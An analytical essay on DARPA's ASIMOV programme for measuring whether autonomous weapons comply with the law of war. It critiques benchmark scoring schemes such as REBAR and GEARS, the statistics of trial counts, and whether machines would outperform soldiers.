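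Making the benchmark compact could weaken it. DARPA defines compactness as the smallest set of inputs that keeps 90% of the coverage from phase one. If that coverage was 80%, the smaller benchmark would need only 72%, although the separate target for phase two is 95%. A team might also drop the inputs that matter least often. If signs of surrender affect 1% of scenarios, leaving them out lowers coverage by at most one point, but the benchmark would no longer detect a weapon that shoots people with their hands up.

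Critics have doubted the programme from the start. The New Republic quotes a philosopher from a rejected team who thought it absurd to pay Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons it will make. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control objects that ethics isn't quantitative, and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. Asaro seems right about character, but a test of legal compliance only has to measure what a weapon does. Raytheon's conflict of interest is a more practical worry. DARPA's safeguards include a government team that evaluates the benchmarks independently and a separate group of advisers on ethics and law.

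DARPA's programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in 2024 that nobody knew whether the project was "even possible". The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, then a visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

### What the teams have delivered

The contracts date from late 2024, so the two years are ending about now. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes the programme's aims but no results. The teams have released mostly methods, the most detailed of which come from Kitware and its partners.

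*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks the Pentagon's five principles down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 "observables" that software can check in a simulation, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. A language model turns a written scenario into simulator settings, and other software varies conditions such as the weather and the number of bystanders to produce up to tens of thousands of versions.

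Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on several factors. For spotting a vehicle, these are the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. The benchmark uses only the rating of the *easiest* factor, on the principle that a success should not certify more than the test demanded. In the benchmark's example, a drone that spots a vehicle at midday from 6,000 metres through heavy rain and thick fog earns only 10 points, because midday is rated 10, the lowest rating in the example.

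Diller and colleagues combine these scores in a way that, oddly, can give a drone a higher score when it fails an observable. Their worked example has three observables with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. The score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the observables the drone achieved, and the "confidence" is the share it achieved. In the first run the drone achieves all three, so it scores 30 with a confidence of 100%. In the second run it fails the easiest one, so its score rises to 50 while the confidence falls to about 67%. Averaged over both runs, the drone scores 40 with a confidence of 83%.

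A buyer who looked only at scores would prefer a drone that always fails the easiest task to one that never fails anything. Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately, and it works as long as everyone reports both numbers. Even then, every observable has equal weight in the confidence figure, so failing to notice a child could affect it no more than failing to notice a parked car.

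This difficulty also probably has little to do with ethics. REBAR's easiest scenarios include finding an object in an open field on a clear day, and its hardest include finding one among clutter in the rain. A truck in bright sunshine is easy to see, but deciding whether to attack it is much harder if a family is picnicking beside it. REBAR can add bystanders, but its demonstration used a small drone that searches for objects such as a mobile radar and reports them, without ever having to decide whether to attack.

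Arkin, Wagner and two Lockheed Martin researchers propose a score that keeps law and ethics separate. For each of the five principles, 0 means that the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, 1 means minimal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that. An optional letter records something beyond the law, such as A for deliberately trying to reduce civilian harm as far as possible. The separation is sensible because ethical merit can't make up for a 0. But the military lawyer still has to answer the hardest questions, and it isn't clear what a 20% improvement on minimal compliance would mean.

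Arkin and colleagues calculate the final level from the mission's difficulty, the weapon's capability as described in its design and test documents, and its behaviour in simulation. They fix the first two before the simulation starts. A weapon could therefore get credit for abilities that its documents describe but that it fails to show in simulation, unless the formula gives behaviour enough weight.

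*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that simulations can generate far more plans than a commander could judge one by one. It proposes that the commander approve a set of ethical measures beforehand. Software would then decide how much weight each measure gets, and the commander would choose among the few surviving plans. The work was done at the University of New South Wales, which shares its ASIMOV contract with Arizona State University.

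The software gives more weight to measures that vary more across the simulated situations. Akay and colleagues write that casualties should count for less if they are high in every situation. This makes sense for ranking plans, because a measure that is the same for every plan cannot help anyone choose between them, but it makes no sense for testing compliance. A compliance test must be able to reject every plan, and if every plan kills 50 people, that may be the most important fact about them.

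One of their formulas also appears to do the opposite of what they intend. They argue that a measure whose variance is similar under every plan should not get a high weight, but the formula weights each measure by its entropy, which is highest when the variance is spread evenly across plans. With two plans, a measure with equal variance under both has an entropy of 1, while a measure with 90% of its variance under one plan has an entropy of about 0.47. The first would get 68% of the total weight. A more fundamental problem is that Akay and colleagues assume somebody has already found acceptable measures, and they admit that finding them is hard for proportionality.

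CoVar's system is called GEARS. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* puts the company's contract at $8 million. CoVar's chief technology officer, Pete Torrione, told Intelligent CIO North America that GEARS defines "a new mathematics of ethics", in which knowledge graphs represent scenarios and the commander's intent. A knowledge graph is a network of linked facts, such as "truck – is near – school". Such graphs could make it easier to vary a scenario systematically, but the link between the truck and the school does not determine how much weight the school should get. CoVar does not appear to have published any test results.

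GEARS and REBAR both use Falcon, a simulator made by Duality AI. If the two benchmarks one day give similar results for a weapon, that will be weaker evidence than it seems, because a flaw in Falcon could affect both.

### Scoring the commander instead

*Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes TEELAWS, software that tests the person who uses the weapon. The company Perceptronics Solutions developed it with the US Military Academy at West Point, where instructors are trying it out in an ethics course. Cadets learn what an autonomous weapon can and cannot do, then play through tactical problems such as an ambush. They divide the operation into smaller tasks and decide which to give to the weapon, which to soldiers and which to the commander.

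The software then gives each course of action an "ethical score", which is a Bayesian model's estimate of how likely the action is to comply with the law of armed conflict. A Bayesian model starts with a probability and revises it as information arrives. Suppose a cadet is 90% sure that a building is empty and then sees a light in the window. If lights are on in 60% of occupied buildings and 10% of empty ones, the probability that this one is empty falls to 60%, and the score for bombing it should fall too. The software also identifies the facts that affected the score most and uses them to coach the cadet.

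A score like this can be useful for teaching even when it is wrong, because cadets and instructors can dispute it. It would be a poor standard for testing weapons, because somebody chose the probabilities inside the model, and a score of 0.8 does not show whether the doubt concerns the facts or the law. The distinction matters because another look might settle whether a building is empty, but not whether five deaths would be excessive.

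### Three hundred trials without a mistake

Even with a perfect answer key, testers would need a great many trials to show that a weapon rarely makes mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

When a weapon passes every trial, testers usually rule out any failure rate that would have given it less than a 5% chance of doing so. For 300 trials and a failure rate *p*, solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.01, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the weapon fails less than about once in 100 uses. For small failure rates, the limit after *n* trials is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

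| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures this rate would mean in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1 |

After one failure in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and testers would need about 475 trials in all, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

Running 30,000 live trials at ten a day would take more than eight years. By then the manufacturer would have updated the software many times, and each update that affects targeting weakens the evidence from earlier trials. This is the main reason testers rely on simulation, where 30,000 trials might take a weekend.

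A large total can also include very few trials of the cases that matter most. If soldiers surrender in one of every 1,000 simulated attacks, 30,000 trials will include only about 30 surrenders. A weapon that handles all 30 correctly could still fail to recognise nearly one surrender in ten. To measure how well a weapon recognises surrender, testers have to simulate it thousands of times on purpose. They also have to count the lawful targets the weapon fails to attack, because a weapon that never fires would pass a test that counted only unlawful attacks.

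### A simulated enemy does not learn

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which soldiers will use the weapon. Simulated trials often meet neither condition.

A simulator can turn 100 basic scenarios into 30,000 trials by changing the light, the rain and the colour of the cars. If the weapon's mistakes depend almost entirely on the basic scenario, those 30,000 trials provide little more evidence than 100 would. The testers could then rule out a failure rate above 3%, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000.

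The enemy is a bigger problem because it can choose the situations the munition faces. For example, the munition might always attack a cheap decoy transmitter that copies the radar's signal. If the simulator puts such a decoy on the roof of a block of flats once in every 50,000 runs, the munition has about a 55% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. Once the enemy learns about this weakness, it can put decoys on as many roofs as it likes. The measured failure rate was accurate for the simulator, but it may not hold in combat because it depends on how often the munition meets such decoys.

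Testers can hire a "red team" to look for weaknesses as an enemy would, and DARPA planned to include deception in ASIMOV's second phase. Red-teaming is probably the most useful way to use a simulator. But if a red team finds nothing in a month, testers can't estimate a failure rate from that, because the enemy may have more time, more people or a captured munition to experiment on.

Field data would help testers find a weapon's faults, as millions of miles on real roads have helped the makers of self-driving cars. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) predicts that AI weapons will have faults similar to those of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and failures that stay hidden for a long time. Armies could copy a method from that industry by flying the munition's sensors and software over real towns without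 a warhead and recording what it would have attacked. This would test the software on real streets and in real weather, but not against people trying to fool it. Combat data would include those people, but the army would have to find out whom each strike had killed, often in territory the enemy controls.

### Perfection or a tolerated risk

Once testers have a failure rate, someone must decide whether it is low enough. *Rethinking Technological Readiness* proposes failing any system that testers can provoke into a forbidden action even once. This standard works for properties that engineers can prove, for example that a munition cannot attack after its timer has run out. It is much less useful for recognising people, because no number of trials without a failure can show that the failure rate is zero, so a weapon could never conclusively pass.

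The alternative is to tolerate some risk openly. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, adapts a method from climate science that combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. An illustrative grid rates each combination as negligible, low, high or extreme. It rates a "serious" harm as negligible if the likelihood falls in the lowest band, 0 to 20%. A munition with a 19% chance of causing serious harm would therefore get the same rating as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Blanchard and colleagues do not present the grid as final, and they discuss replacing its bands with continuous scales, which would solve this problem.

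More usefully, they would also rate the strength of the evidence behind each probability, so that a low probability based on weak evidence could count the same as a higher one based on strong evidence. If a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 comes only from a simulator, the evidence for it should probably be rated weak.

To decide how much risk to accept, Blanchard and colleagues suggest weighing the damage a weapon does to a legal principle, such as distinction, against the importance of the interest it serves, such as national security. In their formula, the ratio is

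(*I* × *W*₁) / (*C* × *W*₂)

where *I* is the degree of interference with the principle, *C* is the importance of the competing interest, and the two *W*s are the weights that the community gives to each in general. A high ratio favours protecting the principle. They decline to assign any numbers, partly because people could regard them as arbitrary. This is much the same gap as the missing exchange rate in proportionality. And no weighing can justify a deliberate attack on civilians, which the law forbids however important the interest, so the formula can apply only to the risk of mistakes.

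They would leave the choice to a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, though they admit it is hard to say who belongs to a global community. In practice, the government that buys a weapon will usually set the pass mark, and people in other countries will bear most of the risk.

A single pass mark for all weapons would be a mistake. Emil Michael of the Pentagon, quoted in The Cipher Brief on the need for new policy, expects "different risk levels" for different autonomous systems, such as software that hunts for sea mines and a space-based missile interceptor. A minehunter that mistakes a rock for a mine wastes an explosive charge, so it can reasonably have a much higher error rate than a munition that searches a town.

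### Are soldiers worse?

A third possible pass mark is that a weapon should do better than the soldiers it replaces. This is appealing because if a machine would kill fewer civilians, rejecting it for being imperfect would lead to more deaths. Arkin does not expect robots to behave perfectly in war but is "convinced" that they can behave more ethically than human soldiers.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops would have treated all noncombatants as insurgents. Troops who were very angry were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants. Arkin also cites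 a study of Vietnam in which a third of the men in moderate combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants.

These figures are disturbing, and the true ones could be worse, since soldiers may be reluctant to admit to abuse. They support Arkin's view that anger and exhaustion lead to crimes. But they do not measure how often soldiers kill someone unlawfully per attack, which is the rate a weapon would have to improve on. Much of the mistreatment happened in face-to-face contact, which a loitering munition never has. The survey also contains no data about robots to compare with the soldiers' conduct. Arkin himself said it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed.

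Another of his sources could weaken his argument. S. L. A. Marshall reported that only 15% of the American soldiers he interviewed after combat in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions. Historians have since questioned whether he had the data to support this. If the figure is even roughly right, most soldiers kill far fewer people than the law allows, and a weapon that fired at every lawful target would lack that restraint.

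Arkin also suggests that robots could watch the soldiers beside them and report crimes, and that their presence alone might prevent some. This could be valuable, because in the 2006 survey 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. But an unarmed robot with a camera could do this.

A fair comparison would put soldiers and the weapon's software through the same scenarios with the same information. If soldiers attacked the wrong target in 2% of trials and the weapon did so in 1%, testers would need about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Soldiers would also make fewer mistakes in simulations than in combat, where they may be under fire or have just seen a friend killed. Those are the conditions in which Arkin expects machines to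 do better than soldiers.

Making fewer mistakes than soldiers on average would not be enough either. A weapon could make half as many mistakes overall but attack nearly everyone who carries a long pipe, and every copy would make the same mistake. The total number of mistakes also depends on how often armies use the weapon. If it makes half as many mistakes per attack, but is so cheap that an army launches four times as many attacks, the total doubles.

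### Reliable for which task, and with which user

*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that testers should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user, rather than look for a single reliability figure. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory jams more often in a swamp, and more often still in a sandy desert. But a trained marine who keeps sand out of the rifle and clears it regularly may get better results in the desert than a beginner gets in the laboratory.

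If a radar-homing missile hits a civilian transmitter in a mixed civilian and military area, the people who fired it there are to blame, according to the same article, because anyone who understood the missile would have predicted the result.

An autonomous weapon needs people to launch it, repair it and deal with jamming, so the article would compare a team using the weapon with a team using an ordinary one. This is better than comparing the weapon with a soldier, and it can give a very different result. For example, a munition that is worse than a careful infantryman at recognising civilians may be much better than the artillery shell it replaces, which cannot recognise them at all.

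The argument is convincing, but it lets manufacturers blame almost any failure on the user. It also makes a weapon look safer if the writer assumes a good user. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* makes its favourable case for weapons in the hands of "experienced operators well versed in the laws of armed conflict", but in a long war many operators will be recruits with a few weeks' training.

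Testers should therefore give the weapon to ordinary crews, including tired ones, as well as to the manufacturer's engineers. They could certify the results under specific conditions rather than certify that the munition is "99% reliable". For example, the certificate could state that crews with two weeks' training, using a particular version of the software against radars in open country, attacked the wrong object no more than a given number of times in a given number of trials. An officer who wanted to launch the munition over a town would then know that the tests had not covered towns.
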